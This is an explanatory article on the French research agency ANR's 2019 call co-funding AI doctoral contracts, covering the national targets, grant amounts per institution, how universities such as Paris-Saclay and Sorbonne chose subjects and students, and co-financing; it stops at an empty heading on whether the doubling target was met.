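# PhD funding for artificial intelligence run by France's Agence nationale de la recherche

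## Why France set out to train more AI PhDs

In 2019 the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), which runs France's competitive calls for research funding, opened a competition to pay part of the cost of doctorates in artificial intelligence. ANR's *Call for programmes* (2019) ran from 18 June to 13 September. Any institution with the right to award doctorates could apply, provided the PhD students would work outside four new AI institutes that already had their own doctoral funding. According to *National AI research strategy*, a chapter of ANR's 2019 annual report, 29 institutions applied and 22 won a total of 274 contracts. The programme is called the "2020 doctoral contracts programme" because the awards followed in 2020.

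The competition was a small part of a national plan called AI for Humanity, for which President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion of public money over five years. The plan's aims included a doubling, but officials did not always agree on what was to be doubled.

### How a French PhD is paid for

A university or other institution employs each student in this programme on a doctoral contract (*contrat doctoral*), a fixed-term job that normally lasts three years. Promising 200 contracts therefore means paying 200 people for about three years each, a much heavier commitment than adding 200 places on a course. ANR covers only part of that cost, and the co-financing rule requires the institution to find the rest from its own budget, a region, a company or another body.

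Every student also belongs to a doctoral school (*école doctorale*), which enrols and trains PhD students and oversees their supervision. The research ministry accredits these schools. ANR required each programme to fit within one or more existing schools, so the call could increase the number of AI students but did not create a new kind of doctorate for them.

In a CIFRE thesis, a company employs the student, who does part of the research there, and the state subsidises the job. The Association nationale de la recherche et de la technologie (ANRT) manages these theses, and ANR is not involved.

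### The shortage

In September 2017, the government commissioned Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to work out a national AI strategy. His March 2018 report describes a glaring lack of highly trained AI graduates and predicts that the shortage will get worse. Much of his argument concerns people France had already trained. A new public researcher with eight years of higher education earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. Villani thought starting salaries had to at least double, and conceded that even this would not match what the big American technology firms paid. Researchers were also losing time to grant applications, and only about 12% of those submitted to ANR's 2016 and 2017 calls succeeded.

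Doctoral students were the future specialists, and they also gave their supervisors a reason to stay. Villani held that academics are motivated partly by the chance to lead a group, and that starting one depends on being able to hire students quickly.

In 2017, only 22,000 people in the world had a PhD that equipped them to work on AI, according to an estimate by Jean-François Gagné, head of the Canadian company Element AI. Bertrand Pailhès, then the government's coordinator for the AI strategy, cited the estimate to parliament in September 2019 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019). He said these people moved easily and that most of them were in California, China, New York and London. He wanted bright master's students from anywhere to see France as a place to do a doctorate.

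### From tripling to doubling

Villani's target was larger and much broader than the one the government adopted. He wanted France to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years, at every level, including technicians with three years of higher education. The English edition on the AI for Humanity site translates *personnes formées* (people trained) as "graduates", which leaves out anyone who takes a short course without earning a degree.

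Villani called for a considerable increase in AI doctorates but gave no figure. He proposed that every doctoral school have thesis grants reserved for AI, with a local committee advising on who received them. He expected the new AI institutes to increase the number of PhD students by themselves, but warned against relying on them alone. This passage is the closest thing to an origin for the ANR call, although ANR ran a national competition, which some institutions lost, instead of providing grants in every school as Villani had wanted.

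When Macron presented the strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018, the target had dropped from tripling to doubling. Two reports differ on what was to be doubled, and neither singles out PhDs. In *Artificial intelligence* (2018), Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, wrote that the aim was to "double training in AI". The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that Macron wanted twice as many people "studying and researching AI projects".

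The PhD target appeared eight months later, on 28 November 2018, when the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, and the digital minister, Mounir Mahjoubi, presented the research part of the plan. The press kit, the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), contains two targets. The one in the overview of the whole strategy is to double the number of students trained in AI. The one in the research chapter is to double the number of AI doctorates, from 250 to 500 a year.

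| Date | Where | Wording | Starting figure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Villani report, Vie publique | "multiplier par trois le nombre de personnes formées en IA" (triple the people trained in AI) | None | Three years |
| 29 March 2018 | Macron's speech, in the account by Campus France | "double training in AI" | None | None |
| 28 November 2018 | Overview of the strategy, French Ministry of Higher Education and Research | "doubler le nombre d'étudiants formés à l'IA" (double the students trained in AI) | None | None |
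| 28 November 2018 | Thesis programme, French Ministry of Higher Education and Research | "doubler le nombre de doctorants soutenus chaque année" (double the PhD students *soutenus* each year) | 250 a year | None |
| June 2019 | Text of the call, ANR | "doubling the number of PhD students trained in AI" | None | None |
| September 2019 | Pailhès's hearing, Assemblée nationale | "doubler, de 250 à 500, le nombre annuel de PhD" (double the yearly number of PhDs) | 250 a year | None |
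| Report for 2019 | Passage on the AI institutes, ANR | "double the number of AI graduates by 2022" | None | 2022 |

ANR's own wording, which is the relevant one for its call, refers to doubling the number of PhD students. This goal was loose, because the call had only to contribute to it and ANR set neither a baseline nor a date. The only firm number in the text is the 200 contracts that ANR meant to co-finance.

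It is also unclear whether the ministry's figure of 250 refers to people who have finished a PhD or people still doing one. The heading above it is about doubling the number of *docteurs*, who have finished, but the sentence beneath uses *doctorants*, who have not, and describes them as *soutenus*, which can mean either that they are funded or that they have defended a thesis. The press kit also gives a total of 1,054 AI theses defended between 2015 and 2018, or about 264 a year. This is close enough to 250 to suggest that the baseline was a count of finished theses.

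If the target means new PhD students, the programme could help to meet it almost at once. But if it means new doctors, nobody on one of these contracts could count towards it by 2022, because a three-year contract that started in autumn 2020 would end in autumn 2023 at the earliest. The table gives no other end year, and ANR gave 2022 for "graduates" and in connection with the AI institutes.

The officials did not explain why the promise narrowed from everyone to PhD students. A plausible reason is that research was the part of the plan with a budget and organisations ready to spend it. Pailhès told parliament in 2019 that every research action was under way, but that initial and continuing education had preparatory work and no complete plan. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's national audit court, found that the 2018–2022 phase had dealt with only some of the issues identified in March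 2018, and titled its account of those years "strengthening AI research".

### Who did what

The government asked Inria, the national institute for computer science, to coordinate the research programme. Inria was to propose actions, provide scientific expertise, lead the network of AI institutes and report each year to a ministerial steering committee. Inria also employs AI researchers, so it had an obvious interest in where the money went. Bertrand Braunschweig, who left the directorship of Inria's Saclay centre to lead the coordination, stressed in Inria's *Newsletter numéro 0* (2019) that his team was quite separate from the institute's research work.

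Three organisations and four institutes shared responsibility for the PhD target. ANR ran the competitions, including the doctoral call and a call for research chairs outside the AI institutes, which drew 173 applications and produced 43 chairs. It also handled the state's funding for the institutes. ANRT managed the CIFRE theses. Pailhès tracked progress across the ministries in a spreadsheet of some sixty lines, but the money belonged to the ministries, and he described his role as getting them to carry out what they had announced.

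### Where the extra PhDs were to come from

The plan combined 200 doctoral contracts co-financed through ANR, about 100 CIFRE theses through ANRT, and the students of the new AI institutes, more than 300 according to the ministry.

Those institutes are the Instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle, or 3IA. Villani had proposed them as places where researchers, students and companies would work side by side, largely free from ordinary administrative rules. An international panel chose four in 2019: PRAIRIE in Paris, MIAI in Grenoble, 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice and ANITI in Toulouse. They are built around research chairs, between 27 and 45 per site, each held by a senior or junior researcher. In Villani's design, funding for a full-time chair holder included a budget for a team of doctoral students and postdocs, so the institutes also employ many PhD students.

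Public institutions, ANR and industrial partners share the cost of the 3IA institutes. ANR contributed €74.5 million from the state's investment programme, and the ministry expected total funding of about €300 million. About a third of each institute's budget depends on what partner companies bring in and ANR validates, an amount that can vary a lot from year to year, according to an Assemblée nationale text on the Nice institute. Nice had industrial commitments of €14.52 million towards a planned budget of €51.5 million.

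ANR excluded the four 3IA institutes from its doctoral call because they would be hosting many PhD students anyway. The exclusion also served the ministry's aim of mobilising AI researchers across the whole country. Pailhès mentioned the AI centres at Sorbonne University, Saclay and Nancy, which had no 3IA label and were building up AI research with their own funds. The call gave places like these a way to get state money for students. Winners still had to take part in the national research network that Inria coordinated.

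The three sources add up to roughly 600 doctorates, but going from 250 a year to 500 takes 250 more every year. If, as seems likely, the ministry's 300 for the institutes was a total rather than an annual figure, the plan funded the doubling for a little under two and a half years. That also depended on the institutes delivering their half. In January 2021, Inria's *Stratégie nationale pour la formation en IA* (2021), a set of slides on AI training, put the number of new doctoral students in the 3IA institutes at about 200.

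The ministry originally planned to sustain PhD funding through a yearly call for candidates, modelled on the European Union's COFUND scheme, with the host laboratory or a company paying half of each thesis. ANR's 2019 call was instead open to institutions, and it funded five-year programmes that could recruit students until 2022. Universities could fund several intakes with one application, but the call did not commit the state to paying for later intakes.

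Universities needed candidates as well as money for PhD contracts. The ministry counted 18 specialised AI master's degrees in 2016, with 672 students in their final year. Five hundred new PhD students a year would equal about three quarters of that group, and companies were competing for the same people. The actual pool was larger, because engineering schools and foreign universities also supply PhD candidates, and by 2018 the number of master's degrees with an AI specialism or major had risen to 35. Universities still had to find students who would rather spend three years on a thesis than take a job in industry.

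## How the ANR call turned state money into doctoral contracts

In 2019, universities applied to ANR with a programme of doctorates on related themes rather than on behalf of particular students. They asked ANR for part of the cost of each doctorate. The winners then recruited the students themselves, in up to three yearly intakes.

### Applying

Institutions had 87 days to prepare, mostly during the summer holidays. ANR required an online form, a description of the programme and the CVs of possible supervisors by 1 p.m. on 13 September. Letters of commitment from the co-funders could be sent until 30 September. A university therefore had to persuade its region, a company or another partner to promise money for doctorates before knowing whether ANR would pay its share.

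ANR supplied a template for the description and refused to evaluate applications that did not use it. *Humans and Artificial Intelligence Sharing Control and Decisions* (2021), Normandie Université's successful application for ten theses, is a completed copy. Its headings indicate that applicants had to describe their AI research strategy, supervisors and computing resources, and explain what the programme would add to the national AI plan and to the institution's own strategy. They also had to set out how they would choose students, who would sit on the selection committees and how they would promote gender equality. One page at the end justified the co-funding. The template has no marks or weights, so it does not show how much each part counted.

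Applicants did not need a final list of thesis subjects. Normandie's winning application gave only a provisional list, on the grounds that the field was moving too fast to fix the subjects in advance.

ANR excluded the 3IA institutes' programmes, but not other programmes in the same cities. Paris had one of the four institutes, yet Sorbonne Université, Université de Paris and the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (Cnam) won grants there. To contribute to the national AI research network, Normandie proposed inviting researchers from the 3IA institutes to its twice-yearly meetings to comment on the students' work.

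### Selection

In its October 2019 newsletter, Inria counted 30 applications for 457 theses, more than double the 200 ANR had planned. The largest application was for 50 theses. ANR's *Artificial intelligence, a priority development* gives a figure of 29 applications. Inria's average of 16 theses per application fits 29 applications (15.8) better than 30 (15.2). One application may have been a duplicate or ineligible.

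ANR selected 22 of the 29 applications, or about three in four, a high share by its standards. It accepted one in four applications for AI research chairs and 17% of eligible proposals in its main 2020 call, according to ANR's *2020 Annual Report*. The comparison with the main call is a little unfair, because individual research teams compete in it, whereas each university had already gathered its teams into one application for the doctoral contracts. The 274 contracts also amount to only 60% of the 457 theses requested, so ANR held the total down partly by giving winners fewer than they wanted. ANR reported that the jury for the chairs had 30 experts from 13 countries, but it reported only the result for the doctoral contracts.

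Sorbonne's AI centre, SCAI (2020), announced its award on 28 April 2020, seven and a half months after the deadline. Université Paris-Saclay (2020) was already inviting applications to its programme in February.

The grants began in August 2020 and were to last 60 months. Universities could recruit until December 2022, according to the French text of ANR's *Rapport d'activité 2019*. Normandie was among those that needed the extra time. It had planned in its application to recruit in 2020, but its first theses were to start in 2021 and the others in 2022, according to Normandie Université's *Dossier de candidature 2021* (2021). In the last intake, a three-year contract that started in October 2022 would end in September 2025, just after the 60-month grant ran out. A university could cover the gap by spending ANR's money first and its partners' money last.

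### What ANR paid for each contract

ANR paid €60,000 per thesis, according to the University of Montpellier's *Artificial Intelligence for the Environment and Health*. ANR's *SCAI Doctoral Programme* records a grant to Sorbonne of €1,260,000 for 21 PhDs, which is the same rate.

Normandie put the salary cost of one PhD at slightly less than €95,000, including what the employer pays on top of the student's gross salary. At that cost, ANR covered about 63% and the institution had to find the remaining €35,000 or so.

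The cost of a contract then rose. Université Paris-Saclay (2021) offered its 2021 intake at least €1,758 gross a month, or €63,288 over three years before employer contributions. For contracts starting in October 2022, it offered €1,975 a month, or €71,100 in all. If the full cost rose in proportion, it reached about €107,000. ANR's €60,000 would have covered only 56% of that, and the co-funders' part would have grown from €35,000 to about €47,000. Universities that recruited late probably paid more for each student.

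ANR seems to have paid a flat rate per thesis, whatever the applicant requested. Normandie asked for €50,000 per thesis, to be matched by €50,000 from the regional council. It planned to spend the €5,000 or so left over on a laptop, conferences, visitors and a stay in another laboratory for each student. ANR gave it €600,000 for the ten theses instead of the €500,000 requested, according to ANR's *Humans and Artificial Intelligence Sharing Control and Decisions*. If the region kept its promise, each thesis had €110,000.

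The co-financing rule did not always bring in private money. In Normandy, the region paid the co-financing. In Nantes, ANR's *AI by / for Human, Health and Industry* lists the engineering school Centrale Nantes and the NExT initiative as co-funders. NExT holds an I-SITE label, which is part of the state's investment programme, so the state may have provided some of the co-financing as well as the ANR grant.

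### When the grant does not match the request

Dividing a grant by the rate of €60,000 per PhD gives the likely number of contracts it covered. Nantes asked ANR to pay half the cost of 15 PhDs and received €480,000, exactly enough for eight at that rate. Spread over 15 students, the grant would have provided only €32,000 each, about a third of the cost, so ANR most likely cut the number of students and kept the rate.

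The Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of engineering schools, requested 27 contracts and received €1,111,107, according to ANR's *AI@IMT Responsible AI for Industry and Society*. That amount matches 20 contracts at about €55,555 each, but does not divide evenly by 27 or by €60,000. The same rate fits the grants for 25 contracts at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, described in Abdessalem's *IP Paris Artificial Intelligence programme*, and eight at Clermont-Ferrand, described in ANR's *Artificial Intelligence for clerMont*. Adding 8% to €55,555 gives €60,000, so the published amounts probably include an 8% allowance for overheads for most institutions but leave it out for these three.

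It is less clear how many theses the Lyon grant funded. *Universite de Lyon Doctoral Program in AI* (Pidal) planned 22 theses in two phases, in autumn 2019 and autumn 2020. The grant of €659,652 is almost exactly enough for 11 at the normal rate. ANR may have paid for only one phase, since its grant started in August 2020. But Lyon could also have spread the money over all 22, which would have reduced ANR's share to about €30,000 per thesis.

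In *Data-Intensive Artificial Intelligence*, Palpanas proposed 15 PhD positions at Université de Paris, and ANR granted €720,000, enough for 12. The university's data institute, diiP, later advertised 12 scholarships, eight starting in 2021 and four in 2022, so the number of positions can be checked without dividing the grant by the cost of each one.

Lorraine's partners had committed to co-finance 24 theses, according to ANR's *Lorraine Artificial Intelligence*, but the €720,000 grant covers only 12. ANR's contribution therefore limited how many students the Lorraine programme could take.

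### The grants

Single laboratories and whole regions competed in the same call. Lecoutre's *Towards human AI* describes a programme built around one specialised AI laboratory at the Université d'Artois, where ANR's money covers about five doctoral contracts. The largest grant pays for 30 contracts in the programme described in Pommier's *Université Paris-Saclay Doctoral Programme in Artificial Intelligence*.

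Many winners represented several organisations. Sorbonne's students could also work at the national natural history museum, at Inria or at the technology university in Compiègne. Montpellier applied with the engineering school IMT Mines Alès, according to ANR's *Artificial Intelligence for Health and Environment*. In Lille, the university and the engineering school Centrale Lille applied separately. Dhaenens, in *Doctoral studies in AI in Lille*, presented the university's application as complementary to Centrale Lille's, whose programme appears in ANR's *AI and Engineering@Lille*. Together they won about 30 contracts, as many as Paris-Saclay.

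The coordinators could have taken more students than ANR funded. De Mathelin's *Artificial Intelligence for Care*, from Strasbourg, proposed 39 experts as supervisors, while the grant covers about 15 students. In *AI for Semantic Data Analytics*, Gravier hoped to double the number of PhD students in the programme's field in Rennes. Thome's *Artificial Intelligence for Health, Physical Models, Transportation and Defense*, from Cnam, reported strong backing from industrial, commercial or institutional partners. In *Doctoral programme in Artificial Intelligence at Aix-Marseille Université*, Talby explains that the university applied through its foundation, A*Midex.

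The table covers 18 of the 22 grants. "Stated" means ANR or the institution gives the number of contracts. "Inferred" means the number is the grant divided by €60,000, or by €55,555 for the three exceptions.

| Institution | ANR grant (€) | Contracts | Basis | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Université Paris-Saclay | 1,800,000 | 30 | Stated | Pommier |
| Institut Polytechnique de Paris | 1,388,888 | 25 | Inferred | Abdessalem |
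| Université de Lille | 1,320,000 | 22 | Inferred | Dhaenens |
| Sorbonne Université | 1,260,000 | 21 | Stated | ANR |
| Institut Mines-Télécom | 1,111,107 | 20 | Inferred | ANR |
| Rennes (IRISA) | 1,020,000 | 17 | Inferred | Gravier |
| Strasbourg (ICube) | 900,000 | 15 | Inferred | de Mathelin |
| Aix-Marseille Université | 720,000 | 12 | Inferred | Talby |
| Université de Lorraine | 720,000 | 12 | Inferred | ANR |
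| Université de Paris | 720,000 | 12 | Stated | Palpanas |
| Université de Lyon | 659,652 | 11 | Inferred | Pidal |
| Cnam | 600,000 | 10 | Inferred | Thome |
| Normandie Université | 600,000 | 10 | Stated | ANR |
| Nantes (LS2N) | 480,000 | 8 | Inferred | ANR |
| Centrale Lille | 480,000 | 8 | Inferred | ANR |
| Université Clermont Auvergne | 444,444 | 8 | Inferred | ANR |
| Université de Montpellier | 360,000 | 6 | Stated | ANR |
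| Université d'Artois | 300,000 | 5 | Inferred | Lecoutre |
| **Total for 18 grants** | **14,884,091** | **252** | | |

If ANR's figure of 274 is right, the other four institutions had 22 contracts, an average of five or six each. That is plausible, since the smallest grants in the table are about that size. Their grants would bring ANR's spending to roughly €16.2 million. At Normandie's estimate of €95,000 per PhD, 274 contracts would cost about €26 million, leaving nearly €10 million for the co-funders to pay.

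### How many contracts were there?

Four different totals are in circulation: 200, about 210, 274 and about 300.

In June 2019, before it had seen any applications, ANR planned to fund 200 doctoral contracts. It ended up funding well over that number, and it also exceeded its target for research chairs, with 43 instead of 34. ANR gave no reason for either increase in its reports for 2019 and 2020.

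The figure of 210 comes from SCAI's announcement that Sorbonne's 21 contracts were 10% of all those ANR had allocated in France. That total is too low, because the 18 grants in the table already cover about 252. SCAI probably used the originally planned total of 200, of which 21 is 10.5%. Out of 274, Sorbonne's share was 7.7%.

The grants support ANR's total of 274 doctoral contracts. In its 2020 report, ANR wrote that these contracts "were signed" to co-fund theses. The total must be the number of contracts ANR had agreed to co-finance, because Normandie and Université de Paris planned to start all of theirs in 2021 and 2022, so 274 students could not have signed employment contracts by the end of 2020. The total does not show how many students the universities went on to recruit.

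The Cour des comptes counts about 300 signed contracts, roughly 26 more than the 274 that the grants account for. Some universities may have spread ANR's money over more students than it covered. Lyon had planned twice as many theses as its grant would pay for at the usual rate, and Paris-Saclay promised "at least" 30 students. The court's total may instead include CIFRE theses, since the 200 ANR contracts and 100 or so CIFRE theses originally planned also add up to 300. Neither explanation is certain, and 274 remains the better figure for what ANR funded.

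### A single round

The ministry had wanted a call every year, but ANR does not appear to have run this one again, so the seven unsuccessful applicants apparently had no second round to enter. The main evidence is ANR's 2020 annual report, which covers the 274 contracts and two international calls for AI research projects but no new competition for doctoral contracts.

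## How universities chose topics, students and partners

Each winning university had to find subjects and students for its contracts. Some universities judged the subject and the student together, while others chose the subject first.

### Paris-Saclay's first two intakes

Université Paris-Saclay, which brings together universities, engineering schools and research organisations south of Paris, received the largest grant for its UDOPIA programme. When it first invited applications, it did not know whether ANR would contribute. It planned for 25 to 50 students over three years and promised research teams an extra €15,000 per thesis if ANR provided funding. Its later calls, issued after ANR had agreed to fund 30 contracts, no longer offered the €15,000.

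For the 2020 intake, supervisors had until 30 April to post thesis subjects on the university's doctoral website. Interested students contacted the supervisor and the two prepared an application together. A doctoral school then interviewed the students. Only those it agreed to admit, subject to funding, could go on to UDOPIA's selection committee, which was due to meet on 23 June.

The provisional committee had 17 members: two university officials, five directors of doctoral schools and ten AI researchers, four of whom worked elsewhere. An elected PhD student attended as an observer. The committee judged each project on its fit with the programme's themes, its scientific promise, the conditions for completing it and its possible social and economic impact. The criteria did not include whether a partner would help to pay.

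The themes excluded very little. They covered basic AI, seven more specialised areas such as language, vision and hardware, and applications in health, energy, transport and defence. One of the seven was "trusted AI", meaning methods that cope with biased or corrupted data and that people can audit and understand. The transport theme included ways to guarantee that the software in self-driving cars would withstand attacks. A student could therefore write a thesis on making AI safe, but the university set aside no contracts for it.

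Université Paris-Saclay (2021) kept the same procedure for the second intake but also asked that projects in fields such as health or energy involve AI researchers, perhaps because some of the first applicants had used AI as a tool without a specialist on the team.

### Choosing the subjects first

For the last intake, Université Paris-Saclay (2022) added a first stage to select projects. Supervisors had to submit project descriptions of up to 2,000 words by 14 January and explain why the work counted as AI research. A committee with experts from inside and outside the university chose the eligible projects by 18 February. The doctoral schools then interviewed candidates for those projects, and a second committee made the final choice in June.

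Under the old procedure, a student could spend the spring preparing an application, pass the interview and then be rejected because the committee preferred other subjects. The new stage moved much of that risk to supervisors, who learned in February whether their subjects had been approved. It probably also left students less room to shape the subject, since experts had already approved a detailed description.

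At the same time, the university opened UDOPIA to all 21 of its doctoral schools and added AI for fundamental science to the list of applications.

### Training and mobility

Paris-Saclay planned two days a year for its AI students, each split evenly between research talks and a workshop where groups would develop new projects. It also planned a residential symposium with a thematic school, and a conference for doctoral students with its partner universities in Lund, Munich, Porto and Szeged. Students could work as consultants for companies. The university relied on exchange schemes at two existing centres, Digicosme and the AI institute DATAIA, for stays in other laboratories.

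Computing power was a more unusual advantage. The campus had a shared platform of about a hundred graphics processors, the chips that researchers use to train AI models. The campus also hosted Jean Zay, the national supercomputer for AI, which had more than a thousand of these chips. Each supervisor could have at most five PhD students, or three in some doctoral schools.

### Sorbonne's hearings

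From the start, Sorbonne Université chose thesis subjects before students. Its AI centre, SCAI, opened a call for proposals in February 2020 and gave particular attention to theses with two supervisors, one in the fundamentals of AI and the other in an application. It received 71 proposals from 33 laboratories and 14 doctoral schools, and selected 25 for hearings on 2 June (SCAI, 2020).

The original timetable gave supervisors almost four weeks, from 20 April to 15 May, to find students for the chosen subjects. But the jury was still assessing proposals on 12 May, during what SCAI called a particularly difficult period, so they had three weeks at most between the results and the hearings. Supervisors who already had a student in mind must have had an advantage.

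The 2021 jury, led by Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor at Sorbonne, met online on 3 June. Six of its eight members came from outside the university. SCAI (2021) lists four main criteria: the quality of the candidate's profile, motivation to join the programme, fit with the project and answers to the jury's questions. All four concern the candidate, presumably because SCAI had already judged the PhD topics.

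The jury put eight students on the main list and four on a reserve list. Six of the eight belonged to EDITE, the Paris doctoral school for computing, telecommunications and electronics. SCAI had drawn proposals from across the university in 2020, but in 2021 most of the contracts went to students in computer science and closely related fields.

### Students who had another offer

Some of these students would have had a contract without ANR. Paris-Saclay's doctoral school for electrical, optical and bio-engineering ranked its candidates each year and matched them with different sources of funding. In the 2021 ranking (Université Paris-Saclay, 2021), the top candidate went on to the UDOPIA competition and was guaranteed an ordinary university contract if they were not selected. In the 2022 ranking (Université Paris-Saclay, 2023), the candidate in 14th place had a similar fallback, but only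 if a higher-ranked candidate for the same subject withdrew.

If UDOPIA took such a student, the ordinary contract became available to someone else. The ANR money could still lead to an extra doctorate, but it might be in optics or electronics.

Applications also overlapped elsewhere. Université Paris-Saclay let each candidate submit two applications in its computing school's 2021 competition and listed UDOPIA as one of several kinds of funding. EDITE de Paris' *Résultats campagne EDITE 2021* (2021) lists in 13th place a student who was also on Sorbonne's 2021 reserve list with the same thesis on medical images. At Lorraine, eight of the supervisors who proposed subjects had also applied to ANR's call for AI chairs. These cases are a good reason not to count every contract as an additional AI doctorate, although they do not show how often ANR paid for a thesis that would have happened anyway.

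UDOPIA was also small compared with the research already under way. The university linked more than 750 theses defended there from 2015 to 2021, or over 100 a year, to one of five common AI keywords, while UDOPIA added about ten new students a year. The keyword count is broad, though. By that count, Paris-Saclay, which awards about 8% of French doctorates, would account for about two fifths of the AI theses that the research ministry counted nationally each year.

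### Who paid, and for what

| Programme | Source of the remaining money | Themes | Choice of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris-Saclay | The university, its member institutions, Inria and partners such as Vedecom | Basic AI, specialised areas and applications | Doctoral schools and programme committees |
| Normandy | The region | Humans and AI sharing control and decisions | A call after the award, with outside experts ranking proposals |
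| Lille | No co-funder named | Explainable and acceptable AI | No procedure given |
| Nantes | The NExT initiative and Centrale Nantes | AI by and for humans, in health and industry | An interdisciplinary group of projects |
| Lorraine | University laboratories and partners | Seven fields, with a third of projects on health | A steering committee, from 31 proposals |
| Université de Paris | State excellence funding credited in at least one thesis | Data-intensive AI | Proposals through four doctoral schools |

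Normandie Université divided its theme into shared control and shared decisions, and planned to balance its ten theses between the two. In shared control, a person and a machine operate something together, as when a self-driving car returns control to the driver in fog. In shared decisions, the machine does its part first and the person then decides, as when software marks the regions of a medical scan that a doctor should examine.

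At Lille, Dhaenens proposed theses on explaining AI systems' predictions and decisions in terms people can understand. Other theses would bring AI into the university's 65 research units, in subjects including ethics and sociology. The main application was health, for example predicting how patients with chronic diseases move through the care system.

Nantes planned to train its students as a group, with at least 20 doctoral projects from different disciplines and joint training that was already fully paid for, according to ANR. NExT, the local state-backed initiative, had chosen health and industry as its priorities and already put €250,000 into each of four related research clusters, on subjects such as deep learning in health and inflammatory bowel disease. ANR's grant covered only about eight contracts, so the full group depended on more money from other partners.

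The University of Lorraine had gathered its PhD topics before applying. According to ANR, a steering committee was to make the final choice while keeping the balance between fields. The fields ranged from robotics and materials to the social sciences.

### What co-financing does to topics

Co-financing lets ANR fund more PhDs. At Normandie's estimate of €95,000 per PhD, €1 million pays for 16 contracts with co-financing and ten without. Taxpayers save less than that comparison suggests, because the partner's money is often public too. *PhD Scholarships*, a page from Université de Paris's data institute, diiP, lists the university's "IdEx" funding for one thesis on monitoring volcanoes. IdEx is another state excellence programme, and ANR manages it.

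The drawback is that a subject may need someone willing to pay for it. The Normandy region, for example, co-financed the programme in line with its own research and innovation strategy, and the applications included traffic in the port of Le Havre, self-driving vehicles and medical imaging. But Normandy's researchers were already strong in these fields, so the region may have paid for what they would have proposed anyway.

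If each of the 24 promises of co-financing at Lorraine covered one thesis, seven of the 31 subjects had no co-funder. The limit on ANR's money mattered more than missing partners, because it ruled out 12 subjects that had a co-funder.

Universities could also fund subjects that no partner wanted. In its 2022 call, Paris-Saclay let supervisors ask for either full funding or co-funding. The university could pool its money across the programme to pay the whole cost of some theses. In return for co-funding a thesis, a partner could have the student do part of the work in its laboratories, while students with full funding had to work mainly at the university.

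Some programmes looked for partners with practical needs. Gravier planned to work closely with social and economic partners in Rennes. According to ANR, the Institut Mines-Télécom wanted 400 more PhD students by 2022 and gave particular attention to AI projects in health, transport, defence and the environment. These fields were national priorities as well as likely sources of co-financing, so the choice of themes cannot be attributed to partners alone.

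No company appears in two short published lists of theses, Sorbonne's main list of eight for 2021 and the list of ten in diiP's *PhD Projects/ DIAI* at Université de Paris. Sorbonne's subjects include memorisation in deep learning, the movements of proteins and quantum effects in atomic nuclei. The thesis closest to an industrial problem is probably one on teaching robots to grasp objects. At Université de Paris, five of the ten theses are in astrophysics or earth science, three concern health, one uses satellite images to study populations and one is about database languages.

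The choice of doctoral schools explains that second list better than co-financing does. The university took proposals through four schools, according to diiP's *PhD Scholarships on Data Intensive Artificial Intelligence*. One covers astronomy, another covers earth science and the physics of the universe, and the other two cover computing and mathematics.

Partners did shape individual projects. Two of the three supervisors of the satellite thesis came from INED, the national institute for population studies, according to diiP's *DIAI scholarships funded in 2021*. They wanted better environmental data on African cities, where censuses and maps are often poor. The supposed bias of co-financing was harmless here, since the partner brought a question that computer scientists might not have thought to ask, although it is not clear that INED paid for any of the work.

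The two lists are a weak test of business influence because both come from large Paris universities and neither covers a programme in which companies were the main co-funders.

The lists also show that universities interpreted "AI" broadly. One cosmology student was to replace the usual statistical analysis of galaxy clusters with a neural network. Another was to extend a database query language, which is useful for data analysis but is not AI in the ordinary sense. Whether such theses help relieve a shortage of AI specialists depends on how much AI the students learn.

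### Explainability, robustness and human control

Two of the 18 theses have explainability or interpretability in their titles. The Sorbonne thesis combines machine learning with decision theory to build "sparse" models, which use few enough variables for a person to follow. The Université de Paris student was to develop interpretable methods for predicting how long patients have before an event such as a relapse or death, and apply them to people with inherited immune disorders.

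Neither list includes a thesis title about robustness or human control. Sorbonne's reserve list includes a thesis on the fairness of algorithms that analyse educational data, but being on that list did not guarantee a contract.

Relevant work may not be apparent from a thesis title, and 18 theses are only about 7% of the 274 contracts. Normandy (ten contracts) and Lille (about 22) built their programmes around human control and explanation, so the national share is probably well above two in 18. The Paris-Saclay entry in ANR's database, written by the coordinator, Pommier, describes the themes but lists no theses, so it doesn't show how many students chose trusted AI.

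### What became of the students

Leaving aside extensions and late defences, nearly all these students should have finished by now, since the last contracts would have ended by December 2025.

The published lists name the 18 students, so readers can search for them in theses.fr, the public catalogue of French theses. The lists do not give defence dates, publications or first jobs. Université de Paris planned 12 contracts but named only ten students, so it either left two places unfilled or did not add the other two students to the page.

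Paris-Saclay promised better records, including a planned collection of all UDOPIA's publications in HAL, the French open archive. It also named leading AI conferences and journals where it hoped students would publish. The programme's managers had to report to ANR on its quality, but ANR's public entry for UDOPIA lists no publications or jobs. Université Paris-Saclay (2024) reviewed how the university tracks the careers of all its PhD graduates. That review is of little help in following about 30 people, since the university had 1,157 thesis defences in 2023 alone, when the first UDOPIA contracts ended.

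Sorbonne went on to launch a doctoral programme in 2023 that recruited 26 students, five more than ANR had funded, according to *Sorbonne University for a New Deal on Artificial Intelligence*, a report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. Paris-Saclay started a programme on uncertainty in AI, listed in CORDIS as *PhD excellence program in Paris-Saclay to unravel AI uncertainty*. Both universities also went on to host IA Clusters, the AI centres of the strategy's second phase.

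By May 2026, SCAI was funding theses that combine AI with the humanities, including one on finding archaeological sites in Mongolia from aerial photographs (SCAI, 2026). The ANR grant may have helped Sorbonne keep recruiting, but according to ANR, the university had already filled ten AI doctoral positions through a similar procedure in 2019, before it received any money from the call.

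## What happened to the targets, and how AI doctorates are funded now

The research ministry wanted to double the number of AI doctorates in France from 250 a year to 500, and it is still unclear whether that happened. The state kept a rough count of the contracts it helped pay for, but the target covered every AI doctorate in the country. ANR's call supported only about 90 new students a year.

### Did the number double?

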